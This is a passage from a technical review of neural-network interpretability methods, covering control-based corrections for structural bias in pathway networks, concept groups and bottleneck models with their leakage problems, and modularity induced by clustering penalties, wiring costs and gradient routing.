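Under both controls, the same units scored much higher than others across replicates. A repeatable score can therefore come entirely from something other than the disease, which is also a reason for caution about the stable pathway units that Glettig and colleagues found in their version of P-NET.

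The highest-scoring units scored much higher with real data than with perfect inputs. Esser-Skala and Fortelny take this as evidence that these units are reliable, but the test is probably easy to pass, because with perfect inputs more than 9,000 equally informative genes share the credit for the prediction and each gets little. Many lower-ranked units scored no higher with real data than with perfect inputs.

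The shuffled labels are a harder test, and some of the top units scored highly there too. This control also measures more than the wiring, because the genetic data are still real, and a gene that is altered in many tumours gives the network more to memorise than one that is almost never altered. This may be partly why the shuffled-label scores resemble the original ones more closely. If all 51 networks used the same shuffled labels, they could also have learned the same chance patterns, in which case their agreement would not come from the wiring alone.

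### Position in the whole network

Esser-Skala and Fortelny compared the importance scores with several measures of a unit's position in the network. A unit's degree is its number of direct connections. Its reachability is the number of units and inputs from which a path leads to it, and its betweenness depends on how many of the shortest paths between other units pass through it. With both the original data and shuffled labels, importance scores correlated strongly with reachability and betweenness, and less strongly with degree.

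P-NET already adjusts its scores for degree, but these correlations remained because degree counts only a unit's direct connections. Suppose one pathway unit receives input from two smaller pathways of 5 genes each, and another from two smaller pathways of 100 genes each, with no overlap in genes. Both units have two incoming connections, so a correction for degree treats them alike, even though one has access to 10 genes and the other to 200.

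However, reachability cannot explain bias between genes, because every gene unit in P-NET receives exactly three inputs and so has the same reachability. A gene can still have an advantage if it belongs to many pathways or is altered in many tumours.

### Subtracting the control score

To correct the scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny used the shuffled labels as a baseline:

corrected score = average original score − average shuffled-label score

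Before subtracting the control scores, they applied quantile normalisation, which gives every network the same set of values but keeps each network's ranking. It replaces the highest score in each network with the average of all the highest scores, the second highest with the average of all the second highest, and so on. Suppose three units score 10, 4 and 1 with real labels and 2, 6 and 1 with shuffled labels, which serve as the control. The averages for the three ranks are 8, 3 and 1. The real-label scores become 8, 3 and 1, the control scores become 3, 8 and 1, and subtracting gives corrected scores of 5, −5 and 0.

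A positive corrected score means that a unit ranks higher with the real labels than expected from its baseline. In the gene layer, the androgen receptor gene AR had a strongly positive score, which fits the central role of male hormones in prostate cancer. MDM4, which P-NET's developers had tested in cells, also had a positive score. TP53 had a high original score but a negative corrected one. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that TP53's importance in P-NET comes from network bias, and point out that the gene has many functions and is known to bias other computational analyses.

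They then tested the correction on four cancers, training P-NET separately on each to predict metastasis. The data covered about 400 genes from 1,668 patients with lung cancer, 1,337 with breast cancer, 1,007 with colorectal cancer and 717 with prostate cancer. The original scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 between pairs of cancers, which fell to between −0.02 and 0.47 after correction.

This is good evidence that a large part of the original scores was not specific to one cancer, but weaker evidence that the corrected scores are more accurate. Four random rankings would also have correlations near zero, and some genes may really contribute to metastasis in several cancers. A stronger test would split the patients with each cancer into two halves and correct the scores separately in each half. If the halves agreed closely but different cancers did not, the corrected scores would reflect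 something specific to each cancer. If the halves also disagreed, the corrected scores would be mostly noise.

### When subtraction goes wrong

Subtraction treats a score as the sum of a signal from the data and a bias from the wiring. But a well-connected unit might multiply the signal it receives. The table shows two invented units with the same signal, but B's structural advantage is three times the other's. It leaves out quantile normalisation.

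| | Original, A and B | Control, A and B | Original − control | Original ÷ control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias adds to the signal | 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.67 |
| Bias multiplies the signal | 2 and 6 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 4.5 | 4 and 4 |

Subtracting the bias recovers the equal signals if the bias is additive, and dividing by it does if the bias is multiplicative. The scores alone are not enough to determine which case applies, so a ranking that differs between the two corrections needs a warning.

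The size of the bias may also depend on how much there is to learn. A network trained on real labels can use a few strong genes, so it may rely much less on chance patterns than one trained on shuffled labels, which can only fit noise. The shuffled-label score would then overstate the bias in the original network.

One way around this is to put the control in the same network as the real data. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, published in December 2025, constructs decoys for genetic variants by exchanging genotypes between people. This keeps the frequency of each variant and much of the correlation between neighbouring variants, but breaks their link with the outcome. In a pathway network, every unit could have a twin with the same connections that received only decoys. The two would receive different data in equivalent positions, and because they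 share a network, its accuracy would be the same for both.

Even a perfect correction for a gene's position in the network could hide a real cause, since a gene may be a hub because it matters. TP53 may be one such gene. It is one of the heavily studied disease genes that appear in many pathways, and *CLinNET* (Bakhshayeshi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) lists it with AR, PTEN and RB1 among the genes known to play critical roles in prostate cancer progression.

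The negative score therefore means only that TP53 ranks lower with the real labels than with shuffled ones, not that it is irrelevant to metastasis. Quantile normalisation guarantees some negative scores because it gives the original and control networks the same set of values. The corrected scores then add up to zero, so if AR moves up, other genes have to move down. One could test whether the network needs TP53 by ablating the gene's inputs and measuring the loss of accuracy on new patients.

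ZAP70 in the T-cell network is an even clearer case. T cells need this enzyme to respond to their receptor, but it is so close to the network's output that it received the highest possible importance score with both real data and control inputs. The difference was zero, so ZAP70 was missing from the list of important regulators. This kind of correction cannot detect a contribution from the data if the wiring alone already produces the maximum score.

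### Formulas instead of control training

Researchers often correct for connectivity in recent networks with a formula, which takes less computation than training control networks. Bakhshayeshi and colleagues do this for CLinNET, which predicts neurocognitive disorders such as autism from genetic data. They divide each unit's SHAP value, an approximation of its Shapley value, by the unit's degree and average the results over 20 training runs on different parts of the data. They criticise P-NET's use of a single run, but their degree correction has the same weakness that Esser-Skala and Fortelny found in P-NET's adjustment. Bakhshayeshi and colleagues also trained a network on permuted labels, but used it only to confirm that the accuracy fell. Repeating that training and scoring the units would have provided a control for the explanation too.

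Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Biochemically Constrained Multi‐Omics Integration Reveals Protein–Metabolite Dependencies Across Diseases*, likewise warn that well-connected units receive inflated scores. Their network, ProMetNet, has two corrections for this. One divides a unit's score by the unit's degree, but only if the degree is more than five standard deviations above the average. The other divides the score by the logarithm of the number of connected units in the whole network.

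Zhao and colleagues used the degree correction, although the logarithmic one is closer to the reachability that mattered in P-NET. The threshold also causes a large jump in scores. If the threshold is 60 connections, a unit with 59 connections and a score of 6 keeps its score, while one with 61 connections and the same score drops to about 0.1. Control training would show whether either formula removes the bias in ProMetNet.

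Other studies check repeatability but not structural bias. *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025) compares the top pathways of a network for breast cancer data when the size of its hidden layers and another setting change, and treats agreement as a sign that the network may have captured real biology. But P-NET's scores agreed even with shuffled labels. The same caution applies to DeepBINN, which, according to Selby and colleagues, compares pathway ranks over several random starts to find a robust set.

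How high the agreement appears also depends on how it is reported. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, a study from September 2026, predicts antibiotic resistance in bacteria with a network that does not use pathway wiring. It lists the 50 most important genes or other units for each of five random starts. The average Jaccard overlap, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both, was 0.32. This means that two lists shared about 24 of their 50 entries. Nineteen entries appeared in all five lists. Reporting the entries common to all lists along with the overlap is more informative than reporting only the top 50 from one network.

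### A procedure for checking group scores

The following steps combine the methods of Fortelny and Bock with those of Esser-Skala and Fortelny, and address some of the weaknesses above.

1. Fix the wiring, the settings and the data split. Decide beforehand which badly trained networks to exclude, using validation data.
2. Train about 50 replicates. If a unit is in the top ten in half of them, the standard error of that share is then about 7 percentage points.
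3. Train another 50 networks on permuted labels, with a new permutation each time. Permuting the real labels keeps the number of patients in each class. (Esser-Skala and Fortelny assigned the two labels equally often, although only about a third of the tumours were metastatic.) Train for the same number of steps as in the original, because a rule that stops training when validation error rises might stop these networks almost immediately.
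4. Train 50 networks on perfect inputs.
5. Repeat the training on resampled sets of patients to see how much the scores depend on who was in the study.
6. For each unit, report the median score, its spread over replicates and both control scores. Give corrected scores in addition to these numbers, not instead of them.

The table shows how to interpret the result for three invented units that all have a median score of 5.

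| Unit | Middle 90% of replicates | Shuffled labels | Perfect inputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 to 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Repeatable, and well above both controls |
| B | 4.6 to 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.0 | Repeatable, but position could explain it |
| C | 0.3 to 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | The network can probably replace it with another unit |

If unit C's pathway overlaps with others, the next step is to ablate them together.

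Fortelny and Bock tested the difference between real and control scores with a t-test on 42 networks in each group. Such a test treats every network as a new observation, but retraining adds no new cells or patients, so simply training more networks can make a trivial difference significant. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the averages differ by 0.1, the t-value is about 0.5 with 42 networks per group and 4.6 with 4,200. The spread over resampled patients better indicates whether a result would hold in another study.

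These checks take little computation for networks of P-NET's size. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used an ordinary laptop to train all 153 of their networks on the original prostate cancer data, 51 for the real data and 51 for each control.

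## Concept groups in image networks

A unit called "DNA repair" in a pathway network takes its name from the genes that feed it. Image networks have no such named inputs, because the same pixel may show part of a wing in one photograph and sky in the next. Researchers who want to explain image networks through concepts therefore group or label the units inside them.

### Grouping filters before training

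A convolutional layer contains many filters, and each produces an activation map that records how strongly the filter responds at every location in the picture. In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) divide the filters of each layer into groups of equal size before training, when the groups have no meaning yet. For example, a layer of 256 filters might have 32 groups of eight, with filters 1 to 8 in the first group.

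Three additions to the training loss then shape them. The first makes the filters in a group respond to the same places. It converts each activation map a into a soft map ψ with values between 0 and 1:

ψ = σ(P₁ a/S + P₂)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve, S is the spread of the map's values over the current batch of pictures, and P₁ and P₂ are two learned numbers that all filters share. The loss then compares pairs of filters from the same group:

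D(ψ₁, ψ₂) = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁ / (‖ψ₁‖₁ + ‖ψ₂‖₁ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values over all locations. If two filters are each fully active in four locations and share two of them, they differ in four locations, so D = 8/12 = 2/3. This is one minus the share of active locations that both have in common (2 out of 6). Comparing all pairs would take too long, so Varshneya and colleagues draw random pairs at each training step.

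The second addition penalises activity far from the centre of a filter's active region, which discourages a filter from responding to both a car and a house in the same picture. The third replaces weight decay with a group lasso on the weights of each filter group, so that the network relies mainly on a few groups.

None of these terms uses concept labels. They reward filters for agreeing with each other, whatever the filters respond to, and people name the groups only after training. To name them, Varshneya and colleagues use Broden, a set of images whose pixels people have labelled with categories such as objects and colours. A filter counts as a detector for a category if its active regions overlap enough with the labelled ones. A group gets a concept's name if a weighted sum of its detectors and their overlaps exceeds a threshold that the researchers set by hand. A concept missing from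 Broden therefore cannot appear in the explanation.

Their interpretability score is the number of different categories that have a detector in each layer, summed over the layers. The table gives results for two older image networks, AlexNet and VGG16, trained to recognise either scenes (Places365) or mostly objects (ImageNet).

| Network and data | Weight decay | Group lasso only | All three terms | Change in accuracy (points) |
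|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 | −0.7 |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation, Places365 | 148 | 157 | 166 | −0.9 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 | −1.2 |
| VGG16, Places365 | 315 | not reported | 332 | 0.0 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 259 | not reported | 266 | −1.2 |

Varshneya and colleagues say accuracy fell by less than 1% in each case, but both ImageNet networks lost 1.2 percentage points. The baselines were ready-made networks from public collections, and each score comes from a single network, so differences of five or seven detectors may be due to chance. AlexNet on Places365 gained many more detectors, 55, but 43 of them appeared with the group lasso alone, before any term was added to reward filters for responding alike.

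The score also counts filters one at a time, so it does not measure whether the filters in a group share a concept. One could check this by sorting the trained filters into random groups of the same size and counting how many groups still reach the naming threshold. Varshneya and colleagues do not report this control.

One test with known concepts used pictures of squares, circles and triangles in three colours. The network only had to learn whether a square was present. Its second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 possible colours, shapes and coloured shapes with weight decay, and for 14 with all three terms. When the network had to tell apart every combination of coloured shapes, it learned the concepts well with or without the extra terms.

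The method measures a group's relevance by the norm of its weights, so it has the scaling problems described earlier. Batch normalisation makes these problems worse because it rescales each filter's output to a standard spread. Halving all of a filter's weights therefore barely changes what the network computes, but it halves the filter's contribution to the norm.

### Aligning an axis with a concept

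In concept whitening, people choose the concepts first. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, collect example pictures for concepts such as "airplane" and "bed" and reserve one axis of a layer for each. If z is the list of the layer's values and μ their average, the module computes

z_new = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

The whitening matrix W gives every axis a variance of 1 and removes all correlations between axes. The matrix Q then rotates the axes so that the example pictures for each concept have the largest possible average value on that concept's axis. Whitened data stay whitened under any rotation, so Q can be any rotation. Training alternates between the main task and the concept pictures, which are used to update Q once every 20 batches.

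Chen and colleagues took their concept pictures from a separate data set, so the main training images needed no concept labels. They inserted the module into four networks already trained on Places365 and trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. In one of the networks, the average similarity between pictures of different concepts was 0.05 with the module and about 0.74 without it, where 1 means the pictures' vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Some of this separation is automatic, since centring and decorrelating spread any data around the origin.

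An axis can also have the right name but represent something simpler. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the pictures with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, and higher for "bed" only in deeper ones. The module also names only a few of a layer's axes, so information can bypass them through the unnamed axes, as it does through unlabelled units in some pathway networks.

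### Concept bottleneck weights

A concept bottleneck model makes the whole prediction pass through named concepts. In the version by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the first part of the network predicts labelled concepts from the picture, and the second part predicts the answer from these concept values alone. They compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** the second part learns from the true concept values.
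- **Sequential:** the first part learns the concepts, and the second part then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, and a factor λ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the answer.

One task for the three concept models was to recognise 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two concept models. All three concept models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong. They also graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, and did so at least as well as the ordinary network.

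The second part of the bird model is a single linear layer, so each weight connects one named concept to one species. Here is an invented model with three concepts that distinguishes species A from species B:

score = −1 + 3 · (striped chest) − 2 · (warm-coloured eyebrow) + 0.5 · (white throat)

The probability of species A is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For one photograph, the calculation might be as follows.

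| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| White throat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Constant | | | −1 |
| Total | | | 1.6 |

A score of 1.6, which comes mainly from the striped chest, gives species A a probability of 83%. If a birdwatcher sees that the eyebrow is in fact warm-coloured and changes the eyebrow value to 1, the score drops to 0 and the probability to 50%. Researchers call changing a value in this way an intervention.

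The model computes a score for each of the 200 species, and only the differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to the striped-chest weight of every species changes no prediction, so each weight has to be compared with the striped-chest weights of rival species. The weights may not be unique either. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a layer trained on the true values receives at most 200 different combinations. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, report that a linear layer can classify these almost perfectly, and many different sets of weights can do this.

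Concept labels can make a network rely less on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the networks trained with concept labels misclassified 48% to 50%.

### How other information gets into a concept

Interpreting the weights this way assumes that the value for "striped chest" contains information only about stripes. Concept leakage occurs when the value also contains other information that the answer depends on.

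It can happen because concept values are usually soft, meaning that they can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that all birds of both species have striped chests, but the unit outputs 0.9 for species A and 0.7 for species B. Both values count as "present", so the concept is always correct. The last layer can now compute

score = 20 · (striped chest) − 16

which is 2 for species A and −2 for species B. The model identifies every bird, and the weight of 20 suggests that stripes decide the matter, although the two species have the same stripes. If someone replaces the predicted values with the true value of 1, every bird gets a score of 4 and the model assigns them all to species A.

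Joint training encourages such codes, because any useful information in a concept value lowers the error in the answer. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concept units had never trained on the answer. They took pictures of handwritten digits, removed all fours and fives, and trained a network to output two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both are false for every remaining picture, so their true values contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second network still predicted odd or even from the soft values with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the first network's confidence that a digit is not a four varies slightly with the digit's shape.

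In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. A network that received the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its units also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an extra unlabelled unit did not solve the problem, because that unit did not consistently learn the missing concept.

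Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in concept whitening: they could predict each of three concepts about digits from any of the axes. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, a variable distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. Whitening also aligns only a single summary of each activation map with the concept, while the later layers use the full map.

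Concept labels can allow a network to predict a concept without using the relevant part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which pixels influenced the predicted leg colour of a bird and found that none of the methods it tried highlighted the leg. This is likely because all birds of a species had the same labels, so the network could predict leg colour by recognising the species from, for example, the head.

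### Measuring leakage

Most of these early results compare the model's accuracy with what the true concepts allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) accordingly defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best possible accuracy with true concept values, or zero if the difference is negative. In the digit experiment, this gives 69% − 50% = 19 percentage points. But if the true concepts already determine the answer, the best possible accuracy is 100%, so the measure is zero however much the units leak.

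Parisini and colleagues instead measure the information in each unit. The mutual information I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer y. For a concept with true value c and predicted value ĉ, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

In the striped-chest example, the true value is always 1 and contains no information about the species, while the predicted value determines the species. If both species are equally common, CTL = (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A second score similarly measures how much extra information the units contain about each other's concepts.

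To show why accuracy is not enough, Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy but different amounts of leakage, then replaced all predicted concept values with the true ones. The last column of the table is derived from the losses they report.

| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated numbers, values from 0 to 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | about 100% |
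| Generated numbers, unbounded values | 99.5% | 99.1% | about 70% |
| Simple 2D shapes, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | about 100% |
| Simple 2D shapes, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | about 86% |
| Simple 3D shapes, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | about 100% |
| Simple 3D shapes, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | about 33% |

In the last row, the model appears perfect on both measures but is wrong two thirds of the time when given the correct concepts. Koh and colleagues saw a milder case in 2020. Correcting two concepts in their X-ray models reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3, but corrections made a model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse.

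Across eight data sets, the correlation between the CTL score and the accuracy that models lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the comparison. An earlier measure, the oracle impurity score from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), had a lower correlation on all eight data sets, ranging from −0.06 to 0.82.

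A low leakage score does not guarantee that the concepts explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage (CTL) scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two variants, and 0.002 for a third, ECBM. These figures come from a single random start and concepts discovered by an algorithm. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the picture instead of from its concepts, so its concept units do not need to carry extra information.

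Good results after interventions can also be misleading. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these models recognise birds about equally well when up to 90% of the concepts are missing. Training exposes the models to interventions, so they can learn to store information about the answer in the list that a correct intervention selects. They may then respond well to interventions despite severe leakage.

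### Reducing leakage

Experiments by Parisini and colleagues suggest several causes of leakage. It was higher when λ was small and when the concept values could take a wider range than the concepts required. Removing some concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the answer depended on the concepts nonlinearly, a linear last layer increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons. This is a problem for interpreting the weights, because a linear last layer is what makes them readable.

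The simplest remedy for leakage is to use hard concept values, either 0 or 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with uninformative concepts had high accuracy with soft values and fell to about 50% with hard ones, as they should. Parisini and colleagues consider hard models free of leakage by construction, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together carry a lot of information about the pictures. The disagreement comes partly from different training methods. Parisini and colleagues train the last layer on true concept values, so it cannot learn to use extra information hidden in the predictions. A last layer trained on rounded predictions could still exploit systematic mistakes in them.

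Hard values reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. A last layer that received the true values of 22 of the 112 bird attributes reached only about 84% accuracy. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend training several last layers on the true concepts before building the model. If none of them predicts well enough, the concepts are insufficient for the task, and a soft model would probably recover the missing accuracy through leakage.

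Newer methods try to keep soft values while limiting leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a leakage penalty to the training loss. The penalty made the concepts more accurate and reduced leakage about the answer from 0.208 to 0.145, though most of it remained. The model's accuracy improved as experts corrected more concepts.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the information in the concept units and reports less leakage on three data sets. However, it measures leakage with the oracle and niche impurity scores. Parisini and colleagues found that the oracle score is well above zero even for hard models and that the niche score tends to be lower for models that leak more. Measuring the paper's models with the CTL score would show whether leakage actually fell.

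### Whether concepts help people

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested bottleneck models with 705 people in two studies. One study asked participants to recognise fraudulent emails, and the other to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right, and received one of four kinds of support.

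| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with seeing only the answer. On emails that the model got wrong, participants were right 68% of the time with concepts and 55% without, but the p-value was 0.047, so this result needs replication. The best teams were only three percentage points more accurate than the model alone, which was right 80% of the time.

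Participants mostly used the interventions sensibly. They changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones in the sparrow study, and 22% and 9% in the email study. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. But this exclusion undoes the random assignment, because the remaining participants may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

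Bogani and colleagues used independent training for their models, which leaves little room for leakage, so the study does not show how well people would do with a model that leaks. It also measured whether people classified the items correctly, not whether they could predict the model's output. The paper cites earlier studies in which concept-based explanations helped people make such predictions, though those studies did not necessarily use bottleneck models.

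*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) addresses understanding more directly. When the model was accurate, nearly 75% of lay participants' changes adjusted whether a concept was present, apparently to see how the model would react. Experts made fewer changes over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved or had lost interest. Bogani and colleagues point out that the lay study had only 13 people per condition and used a version of Blackjack. There seem to be no comparable user studies of filter groups or concept whitening.

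## Modules trained into language models and agents

Concept labels name single units or small sets of filters. Researchers have also tried to train networks so that a larger part holds one whole function, such as a language model's knowledge of virology. (A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text.) If this works, the part is a module, and its name explains what it contributes to the output.

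Claims about modules can concern structure or function. A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if removing a group takes away one ability and little else. Ablation tests function directly, but researchers have to measure the abilities that should survive as well as the one that should disappear, because deleting a network's first layer, for example, would remove its knowledge of virology along with all its other abilities.

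### Clusters in the weight graph

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) deals mainly with structure. It treats a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute values of the weights are the strengths of the links between them. A clustering algorithm divides the neurons into k groups, and the normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well the groups separate:

n-cut = Σ_i (strength of the links leaving group i) / (volume of group i)

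A group's volume is the sum of its neurons' link strengths, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A group with internal links of total strength 4 and outgoing links of total strength 2 has volume 10 and adds 0.2 to the n-cut. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

Any network with a few strong weights and many weak ones contains some clusters by chance. To account for this, the researchers trained ten small image networks on each data set, pruned away 90% of the weights, and compared each network with 320 versions whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. All ten networks for pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled versions, as did seven of the ten for handwritten digits and one of the ten for small photographs. Five of the photograph networks had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffled versions. With dropout, the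 number of networks with a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled versions was ten for clothing, ten for digits and nine for photographs.

The separation was weak even where it was statistically clear. For digits without dropout, the average n-cut with four groups was 2.00, which means that about half of a group's link strength went to other groups. After shuffling, the average was only slightly higher, at 2.04.

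Clusters can also form without any meaningful subtasks. Networks that had memorised random labels for 3,000 images of pure noise all had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions too. The trained networks' average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for clothing. A low n-cut therefore does not show that the clusters have functions a person could name.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a task that divides naturally into parts. Each picture showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Relative to versions of themselves with shuffled weights, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of equal digits, but their n-cuts were not lower.

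They also added a penalty to the training loss. A graph is easy to divide into k parts if the k-th smallest eigenvalue of its normalised Laplacian is small, so they penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues. The table gives averages over ten networks trained on downscaled images of digits, with 12 clusters.

| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
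|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 | 93.4% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues describe the penalised networks as more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. The relative improvement appeared only after pruning, where the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Without pruning, the penalised networks had a higher average n-cut than versions of themselves with shuffled weights, so the penalty seems to have changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement.

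### Agents with a cost for long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, then tested what the clusters do. They trained small agents to move through grids by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. One task was to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, another was the same in three dimensions, and a third was to go to the correct one of two keys. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

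Every neuron has a position on a plane, and long connections cost more than short ones:

penalty = λ Σ log(1 + (d_ij − d_s) |w_ij|)

Here d_ij is the distance between neurons i and j, and d_s is a constant that sets how much length matters relative to weight. A weight of 1 adds log 2, or 0.69, to the penalty if d_ij − d_s is 1, and log 4, or 1.39, if it is 3. During training, the algorithm also swaps the positions of strongly connected neurons with others in their layer when this lowers the penalty.

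To find modules, Soligo and colleagues cluster the neurons twice, once by their weights and once by the correlations between their activities. They then merge neighbouring modules in the weight clustering as long as this improves both the modules' isolation and the agreement between the two clusterings. The resulting modules handled movement along different axes. Nobody had assigned these functions in advance, so these labels needed a separate test.

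For this test, they set all the parameters of one module to −50, effectively disabling it, and ran 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional task, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, the reductions were 91% for up and down moves but only 42% for left and right moves.

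Part of this effect may be automatic. If a module includes the output units for "up" and "down", large negative weights into these units suppress both moves whatever the hidden neurons compute. The obstacle tasks provide better evidence. Disabling a module there did not increase the proportion of actions that failed, so the agent still made sensible decisions with the remaining modules. Reversing the signs of a module's weights did much more damage. In the key task, disabling the module reduced the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves from 37:1 to 9:1, and reversing its signs reduced it to 1:103.

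At the penalty strength where modules emerged, the agents' average success rate was 11.4% lower in the obstacle task, 12.5% lower in its three-dimensional version and 0.8% lower in the key task. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had at least 89% fewer parameters. An agent for the video game Pong developed only one module, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a network will divide into useful modules.

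### One masked update

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets people choose the function of each part of a network before training. Labels on the data determine which part each example may change. Of the three ways of tying weights to groups, this is a training signal, but it blocks gradients and needs no extra loss term.

Suppose a network has two linear hidden units. Unit 1 is for general use, and unit 2 is for virology:

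f(x) = a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x

A virology example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. The loss is ½(f − 1)², and the step size is 0.5. The table shows the weights after one update, with and without masks.

| | w₁ | a₁ | w₂ | a₂ | Prediction | Prediction without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary update | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
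| Mask on unit 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Mask on the weights of unit 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Gradient routing computes the prediction with both units as usual. In the backward pass, the mask multiplies the gradient reaching unit 1 by zero, so w₁ keeps its value. But a₁ lies between unit 1 and the output, where the mask doesn't affect its gradient, so it still changes. Some of what the network learns from the virology example therefore remains after unit 2 is removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) keeps a₁ fixed too by masking the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the last row.

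Blocking updates from labelled examples would achieve little if related unlabelled examples taught the rest of the network the same thing. Cloud and colleagues propose that a process they call absorption prevents much of this. Once the labelled examples have created useful features in the chosen part, these features also reduce the error on related examples, which leaves less for other parts to learn from. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they restricted the updates for the word "California" to a single number in each of 13 layers. After training, this number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not masked the updates for those words.

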